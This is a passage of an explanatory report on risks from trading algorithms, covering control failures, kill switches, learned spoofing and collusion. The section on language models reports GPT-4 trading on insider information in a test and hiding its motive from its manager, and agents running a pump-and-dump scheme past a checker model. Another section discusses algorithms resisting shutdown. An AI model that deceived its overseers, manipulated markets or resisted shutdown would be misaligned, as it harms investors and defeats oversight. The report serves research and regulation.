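| Rejected by the execution system on arrival | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | $163 billion |
| Still available to trade when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

The execution algorithm was meant to spread the sale over the day in line with trading volume, so it sold less than 1% of what it received. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

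The most important missing control was a limit on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The same limit would have stopped the whole order. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by more than a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic and had not reviewed it since.

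The staff monitoring the orders also failed to catch the mistake in time. The team that normally did this was on leave, and its replacements did not pass on any of the 284 alerts about large orders. A second team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the order. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them, and that the regulator had repeatedly warned the firm about its controls. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

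People made errors like this with much simpler technology. In 2005 a broker at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo was asked to sell one share at 610,000 yen but offered 610,000 shares at one yen each. Mizuho tried to cancel the order, but a fault in the exchange's software prevented it. The Citigroup program, like Mizuho's order system, carried out a mistaken instruction, and only the Knight and Everbright programs did something nobody had instructed them to do.

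### Checks before an order leaves the firm

The first layer of protection is a check on each order before it reaches an exchange. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, which it set out in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires US brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must also block orders that look wrong in price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. In its simplest form, a capital check lets an order through only if

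current position + orders still open + new order ≤ limit.

Suppose a firm has a position limit of $10 million, holds $6 million of shares and has $3 million of buy orders waiting. A new buy order for $2 million would bring the total to $11 million, so a check that counts waiting orders would reject it. A check that ignored them would count only $8 million and let the new order through. Knight's position limits ignored waiting orders, and they also weren't connected to the router.

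Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so a working firm-wide limit of $500 million would have stopped the router in under four minutes. The rule had applied for about a year by then, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

Some firms' controls still fall short. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists brokers that set limits at unreasonable levels or exempted some types of order from the checks. In Europe, a review after the May 2022 crash found that most firms had pre-trade checks, but that their practices were "not always robust" (ESMA, 2026).

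### Kill switches and testing

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their waiting orders on every exchange. To cancel only some orders, a firm must know which algorithm, trader or client sent each one. Firms must also have arrangements for shutting a program down, because cancelling orders is not enough if the program keeps sending new ones, as Knight's did.

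One requirement that closely fits the Knight and Everbright failures is that the system must automatically disable an algorithm after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated person turns it back on. Automatic shutoff matters because a person has to understand the problem before using a kill switch, and Everbright's program took two seconds to create its orders.

If a firm's own kill switch fails, the exchange can cancel the firm's orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to do this when a member is technically unable to. Proposals in 2026 would add market-wide kill switches for AI agents.

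EU firms must also test their algorithms away from the live market before using them, and again after substantial changes. Once a year they must check that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. During trading, alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. ESMA advises firms to consider retesting when they change the logic of a kill switch or retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. The Citigroup case shows the limit of such rules, because the firm's alerts worked but nobody responded to them.

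### Do halts calm markets?

Exchanges provide the last safeguards. In the United States since 2013, a large company's shares cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, with wider bands for smaller companies and near the close. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. A market-wide *circuit breaker* stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

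A halt gives buyers time to arrive, as the five-second pause in 2010 seems to have done. But an investor who plans to sell later in the day has a reason to sell now if they see the market approaching a halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. It adds sales as the market weakens, which raises the feedback gain.

In the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), volatility rises sharply as the price nears the limit, which makes a halt more likely. The direct evidence is mixed. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) used trading records from Taiwan and found that share prices rose faster as they approached the daily upper limit, but it found only weak evidence of the same effect near the lower limit.

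Pausing trading in a single share also has mixed effects. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, studied Nasdaq shares and found that pauses helped traders settle on a new price, but that volatility and bid-ask spreads were higher afterwards.

China's experience is the best-known warning about trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes when a major share index moved 5% and closed the market for the day when the index moved 7%. On 4 January the index fell 5%, and soon after trading resumed the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the index hit both limits within half an hour of the market opening, including the 15-minute halt, and the regulator suspended the system that evening. In March 2020, US markets hit their first threshold, a 7% fall, on four days but never reached the second, at 13%.

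The gap between the two thresholds may explain the difference. After the first halt, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would stop Chinese investors from selling for the rest of the day, whereas in the US a further fall of 6 points would bring another 15-minute pause. The comparison suggests that a second threshold close to the first is risky, but it does not prove that China's halts caused the second falls, because other things also differed, including the news and the mix of investors.

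### No recorded case of resistance

There is no publicly documented case of an algorithm in live trading acting to prevent its own shutdown, copying itself to keep running, or seeking money, computers or access beyond its task. A program's behaviour would count as resistance only if it depended on the attempt to stop it, for example if the program moved its orders to another account because staff were closing the first one.

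The Everbright case comes closest to an algorithm resisting shutdown, if Caixin's source is right that the traders had to cut the power. But the program was repeating orders because of a missing reply, and would have done so whether or not anyone tried to stop it. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel, but the FCA's timeline contains no sign that the program reacted to them. The fault in Knight's router spread to seven more servers only because staff changed the code on them.

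Knight's faulty router and Everbright's faulty program also had far more buying power than their owners intended. A program that sought resources could have used that power for something new, but these two only sent more of the same orders.

Public records miss some failures. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes. The SEC described that loss only in its order on Knight's much larger failure in 2012. Firms have little reason to publicise small malfunctions, and an algorithm's odd response to a shutdown could be mistaken for an ordinary bug. A sustained attempt by an algorithm to stay in the market would be harder to miss, because exchanges and brokers keep their own records of orders.

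### Why these programs would not resist

The programs' design is enough to explain the absence. Most can take only the fixed order-handling actions described earlier, none of which could disable a switch or copy a file.

Their horizons are also short. If a program earns r dollars an hour and its objective covers the next H hours, avoiding a shutdown adds at most about r × H dollars to that objective. For a hypothetical program that earns $1,000 an hour, that is less than $3 if the objective covers ten seconds, and about $1.6 million if it covers a trading year of about 1,640 hours. Avellaneda and Stoikov's market maker has a horizon between these two, since its objective ends at the close of trading.

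A program also needs some representation of the people who might stop it. Typical inputs are prices, orders and the program's own inventory, none of which show that an engineer is about to intervene. A program trained by reinforcement learning could partly do without such a representation, because it can learn to avoid whatever usually comes before a shutdown without knowing what a shutdown is. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows that one common learning method, Q-learning, need not learn to avoid interruptions, and that some others can be modified so that they don't.

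Finally, the profits go to the firm's account, and the program cannot spend them on computers or staff. Brokers and clearing houses, which guarantee that trades settle, limit how much the firm can put at risk. The Knight and Everbright cases show that such limits can fail, but the larger positions did not let their programs take new kinds of action.

Human traders have none of these restrictions, and some have resisted being stopped. Nick Leeson hid his losses at Barings in a secret account until the bank collapsed in 1995. Jérôme Kerviel used fictitious trades to conceal his positions at Société Générale, which lost €4.9 billion closing them in 2008. Both men knew who was checking on them, could forge records as well as trade, and had careers to protect.

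## Market manipulation by algorithms

Market manipulation deceives other traders, whereas Nick Leeson and Jérôme Kerviel deceived their own employers. Programs have done a good deal of this manipulation, but in the main enforcement cases people chose the strategy, and some of them used a program to carry it out. The evidence that a program can learn to manipulate markets when given only a profit goal comes from simulations and mathematical models.

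### Why fake orders work

Spoofing works because many traders use the order book to forecast prices. If the book contains many more bids than offers, they expect the price to rise, and they buy. A common measure of this tilt is the volume imbalance

ω = (B − A) / (B + A),

where B is the number of shares on the bid side at the best price and A the number on offer at the best ask. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, call a book buy-heavy if ω is above 1/3 and sell-heavy if it is below −1/3. In Apple shares on Nasdaq in April 2023, a market order to buy arrived about every 1.9 seconds when the book was buy-heavy, every 5.7 seconds when it was neutral and every 17 seconds when it was sell-heavy. Orders were smaller in a buy-heavy book, but traders still bought about 1.7 times as many shares per second as in a neutral one.

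The order book in the first section has 300 shares bid at $50.00 and 400 on offer at $50.02, an imbalance of −0.14. Suppose 100 of the 400 belong to a trader who wants to sell quickly. The trader adds a bid for 900 shares at $50.00 without wanting to buy them. The imbalance jumps to 0.5, buyers arrive sooner, the 100 shares sell at $50.02, and the trader cancels the bid. The trader risks somebody selling to the fake bid first, but the exchange's priority rule gives some protection because the 300 shares already waiting at $50.00 trade before the new ones.

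A fake order probably attracts fewer buyers than the Apple figures suggest, since most of those order books were lopsided for genuine reasons. Aldrich and colleagues measured only a tiny average price effect for orders like Sarao's. But a spoofer who repeats the trick thousands of times needs only a small gain each time. According to a study that Cartea and colleagues cite, spoofers on the Korea Exchange made substantial extra profits, mostly in volatile shares of smaller companies. The researchers in that study could see who had placed each order.

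Spoofing directly harms traders who rely on the order book, and these are often fast programs themselves. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) put a hand-written spoofing program into a simulated market with ten fast traders who studied the book and 1,000 traders who ignored it. The fast traders lost money, while the others did slightly better than before, presumably because the fast traders could no longer exploit them as well.

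### Who chose the strategy

| Case | Conduct | Outcome | Who chose the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athena Capital, 2014 | Heavy trading just before the Nasdaq close in 2009 | $1 million penalty; Athena neither admitted nor denied the findings | Athena's staff, who built the program |
| Michael Coscia, 2015 | Spoofing in futures in 2011 | Criminal conviction and three years in prison | Coscia, who hired a programmer |
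| JPMorgan, 2020 | Spoofing in metals and US Treasury futures over about eight years | $920 million in penalties, repaid profits and compensation | The bank's traders, largely placing orders by hand |
| Jane Street, 2025 | Alleged manipulation of Indian share indices | Undecided; the firm has deposited the alleged gains | Human traders, according to press reports |

Athena raised closing prices without spoofing. Nasdaq sets each share's closing price in an auction, and when buyers outnumbered sellers, Athena agreed to sell in that auction. Its program then bought the shares it needed, mostly in the last two seconds of ordinary trading, which pushed up the price it would receive in the auction. The SEC found that the firm often accounted for more than 70% of trading in the affected shares in those final seconds. Athena's staff knew about the effect on prices and discussed it in e-mails.

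Coscia's program put a small genuine order on one side of the order book and large orders on the other. It cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, or sooner if they began to trade or the small order had been filled. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act as a decoy. Coscia was the first person convicted under the anti-spoofing law that Congress passed in 2010, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017.

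JPMorgan's settlement was the largest in the 16 spoofing cases the CFTC resolved in 2020. The case is also a useful comparison with human trading, because people can spoof with a mouse and keyboard. Programs make spoofing faster and easier to repeat, but they did not create the incentive for it.

The Jane Street case is the largest recent one and the least settled. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the American firm of distorting two share indices between August 2023 and May 2025 and unlawfully making ₹4,843 crore ($570 million; one crore is ten million), according to Outlook Business' *Jane Street Barred From India’s Securities Market, Here’s What It Means*. SEBI says the firm bought bank shares and futures heavily in the morning, which lifted the Nifty Bank index, while building a much larger options position that would gain if the index fell, and then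 sold the shares later in the day. In the best-known example in SEBI's order, from 17 January 2024, the firm lost about ₹62 crore on shares and futures and made about ₹735 crore on options. SEBI also alleges that on other days the firm traded aggressively near the close to influence the prices at which options settled.

Jane Street denies manipulation. Its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the index shares had risen when the firm was selling them (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also argues that earlier investigations by the exchange and by SEBI itself found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). Its appeal accuses SEBI of bias and of withholding documents (Tiwari, *Jane Street files appeal in SAT, says Sebi probe 'biased,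 pre-determined'*).

On 21 October 2026 the tribunal heard the last arguments about those documents and put off its decision, and SEBI said it was still investigating, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI had lifted its trading ban on Jane Street once the firm deposited the money, but by early October the firm had not resumed trading in India.

Whatever the tribunal decides, the Jane Street case is poor evidence of algorithms manipulating markets on their own, because people devised the trades. *Sebi unravels Jane Street’s ‘sinister’ trades* traces the regulator's interest to a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused a rival of poaching the traders who ran its secret Indian options strategy.

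### Programs that learned to manipulate

None of these cases shows what a program would do if its owner asked only for profit. Several researchers have tested this.

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, used a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate solutions, keeps the best, and mixes and mutates them to produce the next generation. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions (buy one share, sell one share or do nothing), and its score was the profit it made in a simulated market. The market contained 900 ordinary traders, each of whom expected a return of

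[ w₁ log(F/P) + w₂ log(P/P′) + w₃ × noise ] / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃),

where F is the share's fair value, P its current price and P′ an earlier price. The first term makes traders buy when a share is cheap, and the second makes them follow trends.

After 1,500 generations of 10,000 candidates, the most profitable list of trades began with heavy buying, which raised the price. Trend-followers then kept pushing the price up while the program bought little, and the program finally sold its shares to them at the higher prices. When Mizuta repeated the search with fixed prices that the program's trades could not move, this pattern disappeared, and the program bought shares priced below fair value.

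The result shows that manipulation can arise without a human designing it, but gives little evidence of how likely that is. Mizuta drew w₂ from a range up to 100 and w₁ from a range up to 1, so the market strongly favoured anyone who could start a trend. The other traders' random numbers were also the same in every simulation, so the program fitted one list of trades to one market, and the list would be useless in any other. Mizuta ran the search only once, arguing that a single example is enough to prove that such manipulation is possible.

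Byrd studied a program that was closer to a real trader because it reacted to the state of the market. It used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The reward was the profit or loss on each completed position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. The program could buy immediately, place a bid just below the market, cancel its orders, replace them, sell its holding or do nothing. Byrd scored its behaviour with a neural network trained to recognise a hand-written spoofing program in sequences of 20 actions.

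| Program | Average daily profit | Spoofing score (0 to 1) | Average daily result for traders who read the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rule | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Hand-written spoofing rule | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learner that can only buy immediately, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Learner with all the actions | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with all the actions and a penalty for spoofing | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |

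With all the actions available, the program learned to spoof by placing bids it did not need, waiting for other traders to raise the price, and then selling. Nobody had told it to spoof, although Byrd chose a market in which spoofing paid nearly 100 times as much as honest trading. The program did not spoof when it could not leave bids in the order book or cancel them.

Spoofing also became much rarer when Byrd multiplied the reward for each profitable trade by 1 minus the spoofing score, so that a $100 profit with a score of 0.9 counted as $10. A different method, which made suspicious actions less likely, lowered the average score further, to 0.043.

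These last results are less reassuring than the scores suggest, because the penalised program still earned almost 40 times as much as the honest rule, and traders who read the order book still lost about 50 times as much. The program may have found a legitimate strategy the simpler programs lacked, or it may have learned a kind of manipulation the detector did not recognise. Byrd accepts that such guidance can inhibit only behaviour the detector recognises.

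A program can also mislead people with words. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning program that traded shares and also chose a number between −1 and 1, which a language model turned into a gloomy or enthusiastic social media post. The program was given no information about what the number meant, and its only reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. A second trader read the posts and traded on their tone. The program's average daily profit was about 50% higher when it could post than when it could not, rising from roughly $533 to $803.

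Byrd concludes that the program learned to manipulate the reader. The tables cast some doubt on this, because the reader's average loss grew by less than $3 a day while the program gained $270. The reader's trades could have moved the price at which the program traded with everyone else. But profits varied by thousands of dollars between runs, so part of the gain may be chance.

Cartea and colleagues take a more general approach than training one program. They work out the best strategy for a market maker that maximises expected wealth minus a penalty for inventory, much as Avellaneda and Stoikov's program does. Any learning method that finds this strategy will behave the same way. The market maker can place only ordinary orders of different sizes, with no separate action for spoofing. Even so, under some conditions its best strategy is to place a large order on one side of the book and then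 an order on the other side, which the first order makes more likely to trade.

How often the strategy spoofs depends on how cautious its owner is. If somebody accepts the large order, the market maker is left with unwanted inventory, so a heavy penalty on inventory discourages spoofing. Spoofing also becomes less attractive as the bid-ask spread narrows, and would disappear at a spread of zero. For every Nasdaq share that Cartea and colleagues examined, a successful learner would spoof within some range of caution. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025) extends the model to several other settings, including a limited trading period and a trend in the share's value, and finds that manipulation can arise in all of them.

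The mathematics describes where learning would end, but a real program might never get there. The mathematics also leaves out punishment. In a related model of a deliberate spoofer (Cartea, 2020), the trader spoofs less as the expected fine rises and stops if the fine is large enough. If a fake order earns $50 and the authorities punish one in 10,000, the fine has to exceed $500,000 per punished order to deter the trader. A learning program won't respond to that threat unless its owner builds it into the reward, because real fines arrive years after the trades.

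In all this work, the program had to be able to profit from other traders' reactions to its orders. Historical records lack those reactions, so programs trained only on them, like the price forecasters that the Dutch regulator found in 2022, are unlikely to learn manipulation. The risk is greater when a program learns on a live exchange, or in a simulator realistic enough to include traders it can fool.

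### Language models and illegal trades

A language model can learn about manipulation from its training data, so it doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio under pressure to improve its results, then gave it an insider's tip about a merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. According to the summary in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 traded on the tip more often than not, and it mostly concealed its motive when it reported to its manager. Even the firmest ban on illegal trades did not stop insider trading completely, though it became very rare.

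GPT-4 failed differently from Byrd's spoofer. It had no trading reward to maximise, and it misled the firm it was working for, so it was misaligned with its owner as well as with the public. But the researchers had designed the artificial scenario to encourage misconduct, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

Later tests had mixed results. ReguSim, a simulator described by Ren and colleagues, records an agent's statements separately from its orders. Agents that cited the rules and sounded compliant did not always place compliant orders. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 legitimate trading tasks. Neither model triggered a spoofing alert, and Sonnet also refused every request to design a spoofing scheme. The trading tasks involved no inside information or anxious manager, so they don't show how these models would respond in the situation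 GPT-4 faced.

Agents manipulate markets when their instructions call for it. In a *pump-and-dump* scheme, organisers buy an asset, promote it to others and sell once the price has risen. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, gave ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 roles in a simulated cryptocurrency market. The researchers told a wealthy trader to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit, and they told the small investors to trust confident messages. The models chose the wording, the timing and the individual trades.

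In four of the eight runs, another language model checked each trade before it reached the exchange. It flagged most of the trades it found suspicious without blocking them. In the run that Li and colleagues examined most closely, the organisers coordinated in private and promoted the token in public, and other agents bought it. The checker blocked several attempts to sell but not a later one. The token creator's holdings had changed by the end of that round, though the records are not enough to prove that this trade was the reason.

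The checker saw only a few recent messages from the agent whose trade it was judging, and none from the others, so it had little chance of recognising a scheme spread across several accounts. The study is good evidence that checking trades one at a time is not enough. It doesn't test whether a model would invent such a scheme, because Li and colleagues supplied the plan, as Coscia did for his program.

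### The problem of intent

In US law, a trader spoofs by placing an order while already intending to cancel it before anyone trades against it. Under CFTC guidance, reckless trading does not count as spoofing. Byrd infers that a firm whose program learned to spoof by accident may not have broken this rule. Mizuta cites a similar argument by the legal scholar Gregory Scopino that the builder of such a program might escape liability, leaving nobody responsible for the manipulation.

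Prosecutors could prove Coscia's intent from the program's design and the programmer's testimony. A learned strategy has no comparable written instructions, and the orders alone are weaker evidence because honest market makers also cancel most of their quotes. Spoofing is also only one kind of order-book manipulation in García Arenas's model. Sometimes the program profits even if its misleading order trades, because it can then resell the shares quickly. Even if a court treated that strategy as the owner's intent, it would not include a firm intention to cancel.

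Other rules cover part of this gap. A separate CFTC rule against manipulation by deception applies to reckless as well as intentional conduct. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and regulators can generally apply it without proving intent. Firms in the US and the EU must also control their programs. An owner who leaves a program running after receiving a surveillance alert will find it harder to claim that the result was an accident. Byrd proposes that regulators also encourage or require firms to train their programs with detectors of unwanted behaviour.

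No regulator has publicly brought a case over manipulation that no human designed. This may be because few firms let reinforcement learning place live orders, so the problem has had little chance to arise. It could also be because investigators start from the orders, where a learned spoof looks the same as a designed one. The firm's training records would show the difference, but the firm would have little reason to publicise them.

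## Collusion learned by trading algorithms

As with manipulation, a program could learn to collude without anyone intending it to. In simulated markets, programs that maximise only their own profit often stop short of competing fully, at other traders' expense. It is less clear that this could happen on a real exchange. In many of the simulations, the other programs don't punish one that starts competing harder, so they may not be colluding in the usual sense. The closest field evidence comes from petrol stations.

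### Cooperation without an agreement

Traders who collude, openly or tacitly, seek to raise their joint profit by holding back from competing. Dorner (2021) explains in *Algorithmic collusion* that they usually need a threat of punishment to keep colluding, because each could earn more by cheating.

Suppose two hedge funds discover that an asset is worth $1 more than its price. Each share they buy raises the price by 0.2 cents, and both pay the final price.

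| | Shares each fund buys | Price rise | Profit of each fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 167 | 67 cents | $55.56 |
| Cartel | 125 | 50 cents | $62.50 |
| One fund cheats on the cartel | 187.5 (cheat), 125 (other) | 62.5 cents | $70.31 (cheat), $46.88 (other) |

When the funds compete, each buys the amount that earns it the most given what the other buys. Both would earn more if both bought less, because they would push the price up less. But a fund that buys more while the other holds back gains an extra $7.81.

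Suppose a similar opportunity comes up every period, and the other fund answers cheating by competing fully for a while. During that time, the cheat earns $6.94 less per period than it would have in the cartel. If each fund values next period's profit at 95% of this period's, one period of punishment costs the cheat $6.60, which is too little to deter it, but two periods cost $12.86, which is enough. Selfish traders can therefore sustain a cartel if they care about future profits and can tell when somebody has cheated.

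Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in 2020 that programs can learn this kind of arrangement. Two programs repeatedly set the prices of competing products using Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Byrd's spoofing program also used. Their prices settled above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other retaliated for a while, then both gradually returned to high prices. Frick (2026) reports in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that learning this took about a million periods.

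In that experiment, each program could see the other's price. In most financial markets, a trader sees the market price but not who moved it, which makes cheating harder to detect.

### A market with two informed programs

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether programs could collude under this handicap. Their simulated market has four kinds of participant:

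- Two *speculators*, run by separate Q-learning programs, know what the asset is worth and choose how much to buy or sell.
- *Noise traders* send random orders.
- *Information-insensitive investors* sell when the price rises above its usual level and buy when it falls below. They could be pension funds or people who trade on price charts.
- A *market maker* sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who sent them. It sets a price that balances the cost of holding inventory against the cost of mispricing the asset.

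At the end of each period, the asset expires, everyone learns its value, and trading begins in a new asset. Dou and colleagues compare the asset to an option that is about to expire. In their main setting, each share bought raises the price by about 0.2 cents, as in the hedge fund example.

Each program keeps a table Q(s, x) of how much profit it expects, now and later, from sending order x in situation s. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the present asset's value. With 15 possible orders, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

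new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × best Q(s′)].

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the next situation, and "best Q(s′)" is the highest value in the table for that situation. The discount factor ρ is 0.95. The learning rate α, normally 0.01, sets how quickly new results replace old ones. A program starts by choosing orders at random, then increasingly chooses the order with the highest value.

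To measure collusion, Dou and colleagues place the programs' profit π between two benchmarks:

Δ = (π − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

An index of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the hedge fund example, a profit of $60.76 would give an index of 0.75. The index also averaged 0.75 over 1,000 simulations with little random trading, in which the programs earned about 10% more than they would have in competition. A perfect cartel would have earned 12.5% more.

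### Punishment triggered by price

With little random trading, an extreme price reveals that somebody has traded heavily. The programs learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price and aggressively after an extreme one. Dou and colleagues explain how this comes about:

1. While the programs experiment, each learns that large orders pay best on average against a rival that trades at random.
2. As the experimenting fades, both send large orders and push the price to extremes. They earn only competitive profits, so the value they attach to that situation falls.
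3. After a moderate price, a large order now looks worse than before because it leads back to the extreme price. Eventually its value drops below that of a small order. Both programs switch to small orders, earn more and stay there.

After an extreme price, large orders still have the highest value in the table, so the program places them. These orders work as a punishment, although neither program has any representation of its rival.

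Dou and colleagues checked this by adding unexpected random orders after the programs had finished learning. An extra order about 0.25% the size of a speculator's usual order caused no reaction on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% set off similar bursts of aggressive trading, which were much weaker by the second period. When the researchers forced one program to trade more heavily, it gained at first, but then both programs traded aggressively and earned less than before. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the index fell to zero.

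### Artificial stupidity

When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could infer little from the price about what a rival had done, and they did not learn to punish rivals. Their profits were still well above the competitive level because of a learning error that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

In the high-noise setting, random orders typically move the price by about 20 cents, which changes the profit on a 167-share order by about $33 and on a 125-share order by $25. If a large order does badly by chance, the program lowers its estimate of that order's profit and stops using it, so the estimate is never corrected. If the order does well by chance, the program keeps using it, and later results correct the estimate. This bias is strongest for large orders because their results vary most, so both programs end up trading too cautiously.

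A program that made this mistake alone would lose out to its rival, but when both make it, both gain. Aldridge makes the related point that markets in general can cope with naive traders whose errors are independent, but learning programs trained on similar data may share their errors.

| | Little random trading | Heavy random trading |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit of each program | 54 | 54 |
| Loss of information-insensitive investors | 108 | 88 |
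| Loss of noise traders | About 0 | 20 |
| Rival's response to forced heavy trading | Trades aggressively next period | None |

The index is lower between these two extremes because there is too much noise for punishment to work well and too little for the learning error to be large.

### The cost to other traders

Dou and colleagues find that both kinds of collusion make prices less accurate. In the hedge fund example, the price is 33 cents from the asset's true value under competition and 50 cents away under a cartel. If both funds trade equally and reach an index of 0.75, the formulas give an error of about 42 cents. The programs' profit is then only about 10% higher than under competition, but the pricing error is 25% larger.

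They also report lower liquidity, by which they mean that a random order adds more to the market maker's inventory. This matters less in the low-noise setting, where the information-insensitive investors absorb almost every order whether or not the programs collude. Less accurate prices are the more serious harm, because they do not fully reflect information that the speculators already have.

### When it happens

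The punishment route needs little random trading, many information-insensitive investors, programs that value future profits, and few speculators. Dou and colleagues increased the number of speculators from two to nine and found that the index at low noise fell once there were at least four. It rose as the programs put more weight on future profits.

The learning error has fewer requirements. It appears whenever prices are noisy, however patient the programs are, but it depends heavily on the learning rate. A program with a low α remembers more of its past results, so one unlucky trade does less damage. Dou and colleagues tried different combinations at high noise:

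| Learning rates | Index of program 1 | Index of program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both crude (α = 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Program 1 careful (α = 0.001), program 2 crude | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Both careful | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If a firm's rival uses a crude program, the firm can earn more than its share of a perfect cartel's profit by installing a better program. If both firms install better programs, most of the extra profit disappears. Ordinary competition between engineers might therefore remove this kind of collusion.

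Dou and colleagues are less optimistic. In an extension, they let the programs choose their own learning rates, and the programs could jointly settle on crude ones. They argue that firms would similarly avoid a race that left everyone worse off. But trading firms have already spent heavily on such a race for faster connections, so they seem unlikely to hold back on better learning methods.

### Programs that build bubbles

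The Q-learning programs in that study react to what has just happened. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes a follow-up with Dou and Ji in which the programs can also plan, anticipating how their present trades will change the market later.

The new market includes trend followers, who buy because the price has risen. Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $50 to $52 (the numbers are invented). The programs buy together at an average of $53, trend followers join in, and the price reaches $56. The programs then sell to the trend followers at an average of $55, and the price falls back to $52. The programs make $2 per share, and the trend followers who bought from them lose $3 per share.

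*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why coordinating on a bubble is harder than ordinary collusion. Once the bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. If one sells early and no large bubble forms, the others have little left to punish the early seller with. The simulated programs overcame both problems by learning, without communicating, a more elaborate version of the price-triggered punishment.

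They did this when trend following was strong. The model also has only a few informed speculators, and the arbitrageurs who could correct the price have limited capital. Trend followers and arbitrageurs with limited capital are common in real markets, but it is less certain how often a small group of similar programs dominates informed trading in one asset.

Mizuta's genetic algorithm also learned to start a trend and sell into it, but it acted alone and used a fixed list of trades. Here several programs respond to the market and to each other. They are closer to Flo, Hall's imaginary program that profits from making price swings larger, and they harm market stability as well as taking trend followers' money.

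### Could the programs learn this in practice?

The programs in the 2025 study took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to reach strategies that stopped changing. In slides on *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang (2025) asks whether anyone really trains a trading program for that long, whether market conditions would stay the same during training, and whether there would be enough data.

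In Dou and colleagues' model, a period ends only when everyone learns what the asset was worth. For options that expire at the end of the day, 20 million periods would take about 79,000 years. Han (2022), in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, points out that millions of interactions can take place very quickly in financial markets, but 20 million periods would fit into one trading day only if each lasted about a millisecond or less.

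Programs can learn to collude faster with better algorithms. When Frick used a more modern method in Calvano's pricing game, some pairs of programs learned to collude within about 50,000 periods. In 36% of the tests, the programs learned a punishment strong enough to make cheating unprofitable. At one period per trading day, 50,000 periods is still about 200 years, so a firm would have to do most of the training in a simulator. Frick's simulated customers behaved predictably, and both programs could see the prices, so the result may not carry over to trading.

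Training in a simulator raises another problem, because the program would later meet rivals it had not trained with. Cartea and co-authors argued in 2022 that learned collusion was very unlikely in finance for similar reasons. Pastushkov (2024) reports in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* that they found collusion seemed to require traders who used the same algorithm and began learning at the same time, and that it disappeared with five or more competitors.

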